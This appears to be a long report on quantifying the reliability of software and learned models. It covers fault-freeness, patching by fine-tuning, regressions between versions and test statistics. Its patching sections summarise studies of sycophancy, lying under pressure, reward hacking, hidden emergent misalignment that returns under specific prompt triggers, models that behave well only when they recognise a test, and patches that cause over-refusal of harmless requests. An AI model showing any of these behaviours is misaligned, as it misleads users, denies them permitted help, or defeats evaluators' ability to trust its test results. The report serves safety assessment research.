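The expected number of relevant faults can be below one when a program is simple and the class of severe failure is narrow. Bishop and Bloomfield report that in some safety systems only 3% to 10% of faults were hazardous, so a program with ten faults might have 0.3 to 1 hazardous faults on average. If the average is 0.1, at least 90% of such programs have none. A program without hazardous faults will never fail dangerously, so the chance of avoiding dangerous failure over any period is at least 90%.

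Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, recommend using evidence about how developers built and checked a program to support a probability that it has no faults of the relevant kind. They see no scientific basis for the common practice of inferring a specific failure rate from good development methods. Inferring a probability of no faults is more reasonable because the methods are meant to avoid faults.

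Suppose a system must handle 10,000 demands during its life. An assessor who relies on the probability of failure on demand (pfd) must show that it is no more than about one in 100,000 to be 90% sure of no failure. A 90% probability that the program has no relevant faults gives the same assurance. This probability also remains valid if the mix of demands changes, provided the range of possible demands and the correct responses stay the same.

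The remaining 10% still matters. Strigini and Povyakalo note that few people would accept an aircraft system with a 10% chance of containing a fault that causes a catastrophic failure on one flight in 100. The assessor therefore also needs evidence that any fault would rarely cause failures, which a period of use without failures can provide. In one example, a car's safety system initially has a 50% chance of being free of faults. After the fleet has driven for a year without a failure, the chance of another such year is above 80%, even under the most pessimistic assumption about how often a fault would cause failures. A single failure, however, reduces the probability that the system is free of faults to zero.

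The evidence for the probability that a product has no faults might be a series of similar products from the same organization that never failed, or a proof or other check that has caught a known share of faults in the past. Neither can show for certain that the earlier products had no faults. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore suggest using a probability of failure on demand (pfd) that is very close to zero instead of exactly zero. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues make a similar allowance for systems with a backup in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*.

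The idea is most useful for backup systems. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) use the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England as their model. Either of two protection systems there can shut down the reactor. The main one runs about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim it has no faults. The other is a much simpler hard-wired system.

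If both systems were complicated, an assessor could not multiply their failure probabilities, because a situation that is difficult for one is likely to be difficult for the other. Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by considering whether the simple system is perfect, meaning that it has no faults that could cause a critical failure. They assume pessimistically that if it is imperfect, it fails whenever the main system does. Protection then fails only if the main system fails and the simple one is imperfect. Imperfection is a property of the whole system and not of a particular demand, so knowing that the simple system is imperfect does not change the chance that the main system fails on the next demand. The probability of both is at most

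p_A × p_B

where p_A is the main system's pfd and p_B is the probability that the simple system is imperfect.

An assessor must then add the probability C of a common-mode failure, such as a mistake in requirements shared by both systems. Littlewood and Rushby suggest plausible values of 10⁻³ for p_A, 10⁻² for p_B and 10⁻⁵ for C, which give a total of about two in 100,000. Improving either system would at most halve this total, because C would remain.

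An Airbus A340 that lost two engines in 2005 illustrates the danger of common causes of failure. The engines ran out of fuel, although other tanks held plenty, because the fuel computer in charge could not send its commands to the pumps. A separate unit could raise a low-fuel alarm, but the warning computer was designed to ignore that alarm unless both fuel computers had failed.

Littlewood and Rushby admit that nobody had experience estimating the probability of imperfection, so their figure of 10⁻² is a deliberately cautious guess. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby (2014) proposed an experiment to test whether confidence in the absence of faults predicts operation without failures.

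### What survives for a learned model

Random outputs do not by themselves undermine the N/(et) bound, because a fault's failure rate can take them into account.

The number of faults is a bigger problem. The bound assumes that each repair removes a whole failure region, so N is the number of separate repairs needed to stop all failures. If a patch only corrects prompts that closely resemble the reported one, N may be enormous. Suppose a chatbot fails 100 times a day and its failures come equally from a million narrow regions. Fixing the cause of every failure for a year would reduce the rate only to about 96 a day. The bound would still be valid, but it would be about 1,000 failures a day, which is too high to be useful. Bishop and Bloomfield mention the extreme case of infinitely many, infinitely small faults, in which testing and correction do not reduce the failure rate at all. Developers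 also have no good way to estimate N for a learned model, because the usual methods start from quantities such as the number of lines of code.

Retraining can change the weights behind every answer, so it is hard to defend the assumption that a repair does not affect other faults. A cautious assessor would count exposure from zero again after each retraining. The bound is easier to justify for a filter outside the model, because the filter does not alter the weights. The next section covers the size of retraining's side effects.

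Heavy use can compensate for frequent retraining. A service with a billion conversations a day accumulates 90 billion in three months. If the model started with 1,000 faults that could cause severe failures, the bound after those three months would be about four severe failures per billion conversations. With a million such faults, it would be about four per million.

But these figures assume that every failure leads to a repair. If a fault typically causes 1,000 failures before anyone fixes it, the bound for 1,000 faults also rises to four per million. Some failures may never lead to a repair, for instance when a user believes a plausible wrong answer and acts on it. The faults behind such failures keep their full failure rates however long people use the model. People also keep finding new uses for a general-purpose model, and exposure in the old uses does not limit failures in the new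 ones. (A later section deals with novel inputs.)

Bishop's limit on lifetime failures is less sensitive to new uses, but it still depends on quick repairs that usually succeed. In a service with a billion uses a day, a fault that affects one use in a million causes 1,000 failures a day, or 14,000 during a two-week repair.

The bounds are therefore most useful for narrow classes of severe failure that people reliably notice and investigate. A crash by a driverless car is much more likely to lead to a repair than a wrong answer from a chatbot. Even for these classes, the assessor has to justify a value of N and show that repairs do not create many new faults.

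Claiming that a learned model has no faults is much harder. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain that traditional assurance requires an almost complete understanding of how critical components behave, and that this is considered infeasible for AI and machine learning. They recommend trusting the learned component as little as possible and guarding it with simpler systems, some of them conventional software that developers have checked very thoroughly.

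Littlewood and Rushby's formula can then apply, with the learned model as the complicated system and the guard as the possibly perfect one. For example, if a learned model recommends drug doses, a short program can block any dose above a fixed maximum for the patient's weight. Developers might show convincingly that this program has no faults, although a wrongly entered weight could still make both the model and the guard fail. A guard against harmful advice in ordinary language would have to judge what the text means, which usually takes another learned model. An assessor could not plausibly claim that such a guard was perfect, and the two models might fail on the same difficult inputs.

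## What patching does to a learned model

When a programmer repairs the dose calculator, a colleague can read the changed lines and work out which inputs they affect. Nobody can do this for a language model, because its known flaws are only patterns of bad behaviour with some recorded examples. An entry in a list of known flaws might be "agrees with users who insist on a wrong drug dose", with 40 conversations where this happened. But the model may also give in when the user writes in Spanish, or when the dispute is about a diagnosis.

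Developers repair a learned model indirectly. They can put a filter around it, restrict what people may use it for, or change the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before each conversation). The most common repair to the model itself is fine-tuning, which means training it further on a small set of chosen examples. Fine-tuning changes weights that the model also uses for everything else, so its effects can be much narrower or much wider than the developer intended.

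### Four results of a patch

A patch may remove only the examples that people found. It may remove the whole pattern, or the pattern and some related flaws. It may also move the failure to other situations. Suppose that the chatbot above wrongly agrees about doses in 200 conversations per million and about diagnoses in 100. These are the failures per million conversations that might follow a patch for the dose flaw:

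| Result of the patch | Agrees with a wrong dose | Agrees with a wrong diagnosis | Contradicts a user who is right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 200 | 100 | 0 | 300 |
| Removes only the examples | 198 | 100 | 0 | 298 |
| Removes the whole pattern | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Removes related flaws as well | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moves the failure | 0 | 100 | 250 | 350 |

After any of these patches, all 40 reported conversations go well, and the developer can remove the flaw from the list of known flaws. Rerunning those conversations therefore cannot distinguish the four results. New inputs of the same kind, which the developer did not use to make the patch, would expose a patch that fixes only the reported examples. Inputs of other kinds would show whether related flaws have gone or new ones have appeared. Only the failure rate in use measures the patch's overall effect, because it weights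 each kind of input by how often it comes up.

Real patches usually produce a mixture of these results, because a failure rate can fall without reaching zero.

### An early test with injuries in stories

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) measured both how hard a system was to attack and how often it failed on ordinary inputs. The system continued short stories, and any new physical injury to a character counted as a catastrophic failure. One language model wrote the next sentence, and a smaller model filtered out sentences that seemed to contain an injury.

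Ziegler and colleagues patched the filter in three rounds. First, contractors wrote passages that described injuries but that the filter accepted. Next, another language model paraphrased those passages. Finally, contractors rewrote passages with a tool that suggested which words to change. After each round, Ziegler and colleagues trained a new filter on data that included the new examples. They trained every version on 166,210 passages, so a later filter could not do better simply because it had more data.

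Contractors took about twice as long to find a failure in the patched filter as in the original. The average time rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it.

The ordinary failure rate did not visibly change. A separate test used 100,033 passages, of which 2,447 contained an injury. The original filter missed two of them, and the three patched versions missed three, two and two. Two misses in 2,447 is a rate of 0.08%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01% to 0.3%. Even if the patches had halved the true rate, the expected number of misses would only have dropped from two to one. The experiment therefore shows that attacks became harder, but not whether ordinary failures became rarer. Ziegler and colleagues point out that measuring such low rates by random sampling is very expensive.

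Most of the protection against ordinary failures came from the original filter and its strict setting, which rejected about a quarter of harmless passages. The patches seem to have done little damage, though. Passages that fooled the final filter fooled the earlier ones nearly as well, so most of its failures were old ones the patches had missed.

The time an attacker needs also depends on who the attacker is. The failures contractors found in the patched filter tended to be mild or ambiguous, but the researchers found more blatant ones with the same tool.

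### Patches that generalise

There is now much more evidence that a patch can remove a whole pattern. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned AI agents running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 to patch ten flaws, one at a time, in open models with roughly two to seven billion weights. The flaws included sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), lying under pressure, and obeying jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

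An agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received the model's scores on three to five benchmarks. It repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours and never saw the test questions. Chen and colleagues also kept one benchmark for each flaw completely hidden from the agents.

They measured how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score each patch closed. If the score is the fraction of test items that the model passes, closing 85% of the gap means cutting the failure rate to 15% of its former level. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the best patches closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the flaw. The most successful one therefore left roughly 4% of the failures, and the least successful one roughly 74%.

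For all ten flaws, the model with the top-scoring patch also outperformed the unpatched model on the hidden benchmark. Chen and colleagues then repeated selected methods on models up to 4.7 times as large, and the gains persisted. They also used Petri, an automated audit in which one language model invents scenarios and converses with the model under test. A judge then scores the worst behaviour in the conversation. The patched models did better for almost every flaw and conversation length.

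The hidden benchmarks tested the same mechanism in a different setting, so they show how well a patch works on new cases of the flaw it targets. They were not meant to show whether it also fixes related flaws. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that lies under pressure and one that follows an instruction to lie. Both produce false statements, but a patch for one may not help with the other.

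The results were much worse when the agents had only one benchmark to work with. A patch for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing, closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark the agents used to develop it. Of two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other. Three larger teams of agents each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark. Their patches improved results on that benchmark, but the average change on the others was close to zero.

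*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an earlier system that also found patches automatically, and reports lower failure rates for sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak.

In their test closest to a released product, Chen and colleagues had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, patch an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of its safety training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a patch with about 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the gap on the audit. Anthropic's full training, which produced the released Opus 4.8, closed 72%. Chen and colleagues measured only ten flaws, and they did not test whether such gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

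All of these failures were common before patching. Chen and colleagues used a benchmark only if the unpatched model scored below 90% on it, and the average benchmark had about 200 items. Cutting a failure rate from 40% to 6% is a real improvement, but it gives little evidence about whether patching works on a failure that happens once in a million conversations. The agents had no score to improve for failures too rare or too new to have a benchmark.

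Patches that improved benchmark scores did not always improve behaviour in the audit. For deception, Chen and colleagues audited four patches from different points in the ranking, using a ten-point scale where lower is safer. The unpatched model scored 7.5. The lowest-ranked patch improved the benchmark scores slightly but raised the audit score to 8.1. A patch from the middle of the ranking scored 5.4 and the top-ranked patch scored 5.7, a difference within the margin of error, so the benchmark gains between the middle and the top of the ranking may not have improved behaviour outside the benchmarks.

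### Side effects on other behaviour

A model can avoid harmful answers by refusing more requests of every kind. On one jailbreak benchmark, patches that failed a check for refusing too many harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap, while patches that passed closed 28.6%. In the worst cases, the model complied with 6% of harmless requests, when passing required at least 58%.

Checks can miss smaller losses. In the ten main runs, the chosen patches all lowered the model's score for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Chen and colleagues' check passed these patches because, with only 200 test prompts, it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Giving a ten-sentence summary to a user who asked for three sentences is also a failure, though not a severe one.

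Reducing one harm usually did not require worsening another. In two week-long runs, Chen and colleagues had agents try to reduce ten kinds of harm at once in models with 32 billion and 72 billion weights. Both models ended up safer on all ten. The average audit score fell from 6.20 to 4.92 for the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 for the larger one. Of the 340 patches scored on the smaller model, 116 reduced all ten kinds of harm, but 135 made the model at least slightly worse on harmful uplift, meaning help with dangerous tasks.

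The main trade-off was again with helpfulness. Chen and colleagues rejected the highest-scoring patch for the smaller model, which scored 48 points to the eventual winner's 22, because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests. They also rejected any patch that made the model noticeably more likely to recognise that it was being tested, since such a model might behave well only during tests.

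Some methods seem to reduce one flaw while worsening another. *Consistency training* rewards a model for behaving the same way when its inputs or samples vary. In experiments on models with deliberately induced flaws, *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) found that it suppressed reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole in how its work is scored, but made sycophancy worse. The proposed explanation is that the method strengthens whatever behaviour is already stable, which can include sycophancy. Induced flaws may respond differently from those that arise in ordinary training, so the result is better read as a warning about the method than as an estimate of how often this happens.

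### Patches that hide a flaw

A patch can also make a failure depend on a detail of the prompt that the usual tests leave out. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues studied this in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), using a flaw called emergent misalignment. In this flaw, a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without a warning, may begin to behave badly in unrelated conversations, for instance by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice.

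In the experiment closest to an ordinary patch, GPT-4o was fine-tuned on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The rate of misaligned answers to the standard test questions dropped almost to zero. When the same questions came with a system prompt telling the model to format its answer as Python code, the rate was about ten times higher, at 0.41%. The original GPT-4o had a rate of zero.

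This patch still helped a lot. Models that Dubiński and colleagues trained on a mixture with 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers 25% of the time under the same system prompt. The 0.41% figure rests on few failures, since they sampled only 100 answers to each of eight questions from each of three models, so it is better evidence that some misalignment remained after the patch than of how much.

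The effect was larger when the training data mixed good and bad examples from the start. GPT-4o was trained on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest for harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when the road trip in "Hey I feel bored on a road trip" was changed to a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. The rates for two other questions related to the sea were 4.3% and 1.4%.

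The effect on the overall failure rate depends on the operational profile. If one conversation in 1,000 involves the sea and the model fails in 5% of those, it fails in 50 conversations per million. A tester who asks only general questions will record none of these failures, however many answers they collect.

Dubiński and colleagues also studied *inoculation prompting*, in which developers add an instruction to the training data that makes the bad behaviour seem expected. This is meant to keep the model from adopting the behaviour in general. In one test, they trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of unusually formatted answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers when a prompt used that format. Of ten models trained with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", seven did so in at most 1% of answers.

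But when the same instruction appeared at test time, the rate was close to 100%. The opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, also brought the behaviour back in some models. Such a patch lowers the failure rate only if the trigger is rare enough. If the model always fails with the trigger and never without it, the trigger must appear in fewer than 31% of these conversations. A different inoculation instruction worked better, and the behaviour returned only when the wording was very close to the original.

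These experiments are small and somewhat artificial, but developers do use the methods. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training its production models, and a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues found that it greatly reduced emergent misalignment there. The same study found that after further training from human feedback, one model's misalignment depended on context.

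Training a model on its own answers, as production training often does, reduced the problem but did not always remove it. In another experiment, when the test prompt repeated the inoculation instruction, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers and 21.6% after training on another model's. Dubiński and colleagues conclude that all these methods can still be worth using, as long as developers do not treat a clean result on standard tests as proof that the flaw is gone.

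### Regressions between versions

A new version of a model usually contains many changes at once, and it fails on some inputs that the old version handled correctly. Sheng and Lu (2026) call each such failure a negative flip in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. They compared successive versions of open models with seven to nine billion weights on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming.

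In one comparison on 3,000 multiple-choice questions, the newer Qwen3 scored 2.1 percentage points higher than Qwen2.5. But it missed 365 (29%) of the 1,245 questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly. Given its higher overall score, it must have correctly answered about 430 questions that Qwen2.5 had missed.

If a developer had recorded all 1,755 of the old model's wrong answers as known flaws and tested the new model only on those, the list would have shrunk by about 24%. That test would have missed 365 new wrong answers. Including those, the total number of wrong answers fell by less than 4%.

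Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses, which any change to the model could have altered. Sheng and Lu also had the models answer without reasoning first, which makes multiple-choice questions harder. On simple mathematics problems, the old Qwen model was right more than 90% of the time, and the new one got only 2.6% of those correctly answered questions wrong. Across all the tests and all five pairs of versions within a model family, this share ranged from 2.6% to 55%. These models are small, and a wrong answer in an exam is not a severe failure. Still, the losses are large enough to cast doubt on the last section's assumption that a repair leaves the rest of the system unchanged.

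Regressions also occur in newer commercial models. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined models that judge how relevant a document is to a search. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite did better overall than version 3.1 but was wrong on 5.7% of the cases the older version had judged correctly.

In some safety tests, however, improvements far outnumber regressions. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) tested coding agents four times on each of several hundred pairings of a task with the software that connects the model to its tools. Claude Opus 4.6 caused harm at least once in 403 of 719 pairings, and Opus 4.8 did so in 183. The newer model caused no harm in 227 pairings where the older one had, and the reverse happened in seven. For two versions of Qwen, the figures were 310 and five.

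These tests also measured how often the models failed where a flaw remained. In the 176 combinations where both versions of Opus caused harm at least once, the average share of harmful runs fell from 95.0% to 76.6%. A count of vulnerable combinations would not show this improvement. With only four runs per combination, one that causes harm 10% of the time has a 66% chance of causing none in the test, so some of the 227 may still be unsafe. The comparison also cannot show which changes in training were responsible.

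Newer models are not always safer. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) used an automated search for harmful prompts against three generations of Google's open Gemma models. The attacks succeeded 19.0% of the time against Gemma 2 and 33.7% against Gemma 3. Gemma 3 did worse in each of the three repetitions, but three are too few to establish the difference statistically. The cause is also uncertain. Gemma 3 was the first generation to accept images, and the changes this required may have disrupted earlier safety training. Alternatively, the attacks may have worked better because the model was more capable.

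Attacks that worked on one generation succeeded only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time on another. A developer who tested Gemma 3 only with prompts that had worked on Gemma 2 would therefore have seen few failures, although a new search for attacks succeeded a third of the time.

Comparing only two versions of a model can miss a temporary regression. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) tracked the gap between how often models write working code and how often that code is also secure. In three model families, the gap widened in a middle version and later narrowed, at least when the test allowed 50 attempts at each task. A comparison of the first and latest versions would have shown only the improvement, even though people who used the middle version would have faced extra risk.

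Careful testing before each release can still miss a serious flaw. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment that severe. It also found that what it calls biased reasoning had become less common in successive production models, and it suspects changes in training are the reason. Anthropic has since added tests for the behaviour behind the incidents, including a faulty security exercise with no permitted solution.

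## What a record without failures can show

After patching the known flaws, a developer may test the system again and see no failures. But a system that fails fairly often can pass every test if there are only a few. The number of tests determines which failure rates the result can rule out.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails with probability p on each use, that one use does not affect another, and that the tests follow the operational profile. The probability of n uses in a row without failure is

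(1 − p)^n

To find a 95% upper bound on p, one looks for the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. Taking logarithms of both sides therefore gives np ≈ −ln 0.05, which is 2.996, so

p ≈ 3/n

For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. A single failure in the n tests would raise the 95% bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

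After a million clean test conversations, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as three per million. At a billion conversations a day, that would be 3,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests cannot show that. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take three billion clean test conversations.

Industrial standards use the same arithmetic. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a table from IEC 61508 for software that a supplier wants to approve on its past record. At the strictest of the standard's four safety levels, the software needs 300,000 demands without failure for 95% confidence, or 460,000 for 99%. For equipment in continuous operation, 95% confidence requires three billion hours without failure, or about 340,000 years.

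### The chance of further clean use

A 95% bound describes how surprising the record would be at a given failure rate. It does not give the probability that the system will keep working, which matters more to users. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that probability with Bayesian statistics. An assessor starts with a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, called the prior, and revises it using the record.

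To represent an assessor who knows nothing in advance, they treat every failure rate λ as equally likely. After a time t₀ without failure, high rates have become implausible, and the probability density for λ is t₀e^(−λt₀). A system with rate λ survives a further time t with probability e^(−λt). Averaging this over the revised distribution gives

t₀/(t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this is one half, so however long a system has run without failure, it has only even odds of running that long again without one. After a million conversations without failure, the chance of another million without failure is 50%, and the chance of a day with a billion conversations and no failures is about one in 1,000. An assessor who wants even odds of a billion hours without failure, and has no other information, must first watch the system run for a billion hours without one.

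Littlewood and Strigini concede that total ignorance is unrealistic, but their example with a better-informed assessor is no more encouraging. The target is an even chance of surviving a million hours, and the test lasts only 1,000. In one case that just meets the target, the assessor already put this chance at 45.8% before the test. Running for 1,000 hours without a failure raised it to 50%, so nearly all the confidence came from the assessor's prior belief.

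Such a prior could come from the developer's past work. If n earlier products all met the target and the assessor knows nothing else, the next one has a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of meeting it. After eight successes in eight products, that is 90%. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this optimistic, because it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between software projects.

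### Testing for life-critical rates

For the most demanding reliability targets, the necessary tests can take longer than recorded history. In their 1993 NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for 1.14 million years on average before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure, and one failure gives only a rough estimate of the rate.

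They also asked whether testers could save time by fixing faults and extrapolating the improvement, instead of testing the final version from scratch. (The debugging table in "How much removing a fault lowers the failure rate" suggests the improvement would be slow.) They fitted a trend to the failure rates of six programs from Nagel and Skrivan's experiment and extended it to the target. Even if the trend continued perfectly, the last fault the testers had to find would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear, depending on the program.

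Butler and Finelli found that testing is manageable in one case, when a system receives inputs rarely and testers can run it much faster than real time. With one input a day in service and a tenth of a second per test, testing takes 1.3 years instead of 1.14 million. They thought this was of little use for flight controls, which process ten or more inputs a second.

Language models are much better suited to fast testing because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. A billion test conversations would be expensive but would not take centuries. Checking the results is harder. If a person spent one minute on each conversation, a billion would take more than 8,000 working years. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted a similar shift in conventional software, where cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so doubts about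 the test equipment and the oracle (the means of judging whether an output is correct) became more important. They also denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

Driverless cars are harder to test quickly because road testing happens in real time. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock examined how many miles are needed in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organization RAND. Daniels and Tudor cite it for the amount of operation that a statistically significant result requires. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars match that rate would take about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would need six years to cover that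 distance.

Proving that the cars are safer than human drivers takes much longer. If they were 20% safer, testers would have to distinguish a rate of 0.8 fatal crashes per 100 million miles from a rate of 1. That would take more than five billion miles, or over a century for the same fleet. Crashes without deaths are more common, so testers need fewer miles to detect an improvement in them. A later section covers what can be learned about these crashes from Waymo's mileage.

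### Conservative Bayesian inference

Assessors usually know something about a system besides its test results, but few can express it as a complete probability distribution. This difficulty arose in the licensing of the Sizewell B reactor in the early 1990s. According to Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, the software protection system was supposed to have a probability of failure on demand of at most 10⁻⁴. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this, so the regulators accepted 10⁻³ after a review showed that the plant would still be safe enough. Some of those involved seem to have reasoned that if they were fairly confident the probability was at most 10⁻⁴, they could treat it as certain to be at most 10⁻³.

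Bishop and colleagues worked out when such reasoning is valid. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, needs only one statement from the assessor, such as "I am 99% confident that the probability of failure on demand is at most 0.0005". Many prior distributions fit this statement, and the method uses the one that gives the highest probability that the next demand fails.

Let y be the claimed limit and x the remaining doubt. Before any tests, the worst prior places a probability of 1 − x on a pfd of exactly y, and a probability of x on a system that always fails. The probability that the next demand fails is then

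x + y − xy

With a doubt of 1% and a limit of 0.0005, the formula gives 0.0105, about 20 times the claimed limit. It also seriously weakens the Sizewell argument, because treating a limit of 10⁻³ as certain would require 99.91% confidence in a limit of 10⁻⁴.

A few clean tests help a great deal. A system that always fails cannot pass one, so the worst-case prior must have its 1% doubt at a lower failure rate. After 50 clean demands, the worst-case probability of failure on the next drops from 0.0105 to 0.00057. Without the original claim, the same 50 demands would leave a 95% upper bound of about 6% on the failure rate. The tests mostly rule out a disastrous system, and the rest of the confidence comes from the original claim.

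A similar claim can reduce the amount of testing a chatbot needs. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that severe failures occur in at most one conversation per million. After 100,000 test conversations without a severe failure, the worst-case probability of failure is about 1.4 per million. If the assessor had no such prior claim and treated all failure rates as equally likely before testing, the expected probability after the same tests would be about ten per million. Reaching 1.4 per million would then take about 700,000 failure-free conversations, or 600,000 more than with the claim.

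The replacement is only as good as the reasons for the claim. Further testing also cannot lower the worst case below the limit the assessor first named. In the chatbot example, that limit is one per million, which still allows 1,000 severe failures a day at a billion conversations a day. The assessor could name a lower limit, but Bishop and colleagues warn that experts are very poor at estimating such extreme probabilities.

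The floor disappears if the assessor gives some probability to the system having no faults. Suppose that, in the earlier example, 50 of the 99 percentage points of confidence were assigned to zero faults. Ten thousand demands without a failure would then bring the worst case down to about 0.00003, well below the original limit of 0.0005. Such confidence in zero faults is plausible for a simple protection system whose designers have proved parts of it correct, but it is hard to defend for a learned model, for the reasons given in the previous sections.

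Bishop and colleagues add that the worst prior depends on the question. An assessor who has calculated the worst-case probability for the next demand needs a new calculation, with its own worst prior, to find the chance of surviving 1,000 demands. Multiplying out the first result does not give the right answer.

### Measuring the reliability of learned models

All these formulas treat the system as a black box, so they apply to learned models as well as conventional software. Researchers have also tried to use what they know about how learned models fail.

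A small change to a picture can alter an image classifier's answer, even when people can see no difference. Many robustness tests check only whether any such change exists for a given picture. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue that the proportion of slightly altered pictures the model gets wrong is more useful. Their method estimates this proportion for small regions of the input space in which every picture should have the same label, then weights each region by how often its pictures come up in use. The total is the probability that the model misclassifies a random input.

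Suppose that 99% of a car camera's pictures resemble a set of daytime test pictures and 1% resemble a set taken at dusk. The classifier labels every test picture correctly, but it mislabels 0.01% of variations of the daytime pictures and 5% of variations of the dusk pictures. The overall probability of misclassification is about six in 10,000, and dusk accounts for five of those six. A tester who used only the original pictures would record no failures.

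Dong and colleagues tried the method on simulated underwater vehicles and a real ground vehicle. It is difficult to extend to language because text has no obvious equivalent of a slightly changed picture. Zhao warns that requests for different things can be close together in a model's internal representation.

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) proposes HIP-LLM, a method that measures reliability as the probability that a model will complete a given number of future tasks without failure. The method groups tasks into broad domains, such as law and coding, then into narrower ones, such as Python and C++. Results on Python tasks affect the estimate for C++ but not for law. HIP-LLM then weights the domains by how often each is expected to come up in use (the operational profile).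 It uses a set of plausible priors rather than a single one, and reports the range of estimates they give.

The profile can matter more than the model's score on any one test. GPT-4o's scores of 90.9% and 55.2% on two reading tests, mentioned in the first section, come from the evaluation of HIP-LLM. If the questions are independent, a user's chance of getting ten right answers in a row would be about 26% with one of the two mixes of questions described there and about 0.5% with the other. The mixes are invented, and Zhao notes that nobody measured how often real users ask each kind of question.

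Zhao concludes that a model has no single reliability figure, because reliability is specific to a group of users and a version of a service. In his example, a company will accept a customer-support chatbot only if the 95% upper bound on its rate of serious failures in billing disputes is below 2.5%. Serious failures include materially wrong advice and disclosure of private account information. The estimated rate is 1.8%, but the upper bound is 2.9%, so the company should not accept the chatbot yet. Twelve failures in about 670 independent conversations would give figures like these. With no failures, about 120 conversations would have been enough to meet the company's requirement.

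### When observations depend on one another

The rule of three assumes that tests are independent, but repeated attempts at the same task often are not. Recent studies of AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps, show how large the effect of this dependence can be.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) had each agent attempt each of 507 business tasks 20 times. It reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.3% of its attempts. If every attempt at every task had the same chance of success, the probability of 20 successes in a row would be about one in 50,000. The estimated probability for a randomly chosen task was 46.9%, because Astra completed many tasks nearly every time and failed on others nearly every time.

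Agents with a high chance of succeeding at least once can still be unreliable. Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once, but its estimated chance of succeeding 20 times out of 20 was 17.6%. An earlier study, *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), found a similar gap in a GPT-5-based agent that operates a computer. The agent solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts, and about 36% all ten times. Other failures persist across repeated attempts. On one type of task in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), 11 of 13 agents failed at least one of their three attempts at every task.

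Runs can also vary in ways other than whether they succeed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes separate measures for whether an agent takes similar steps each time and whether its costs stay similar. An agent that reaches the right result through different steps each time is harder to audit and may fail in different ways.

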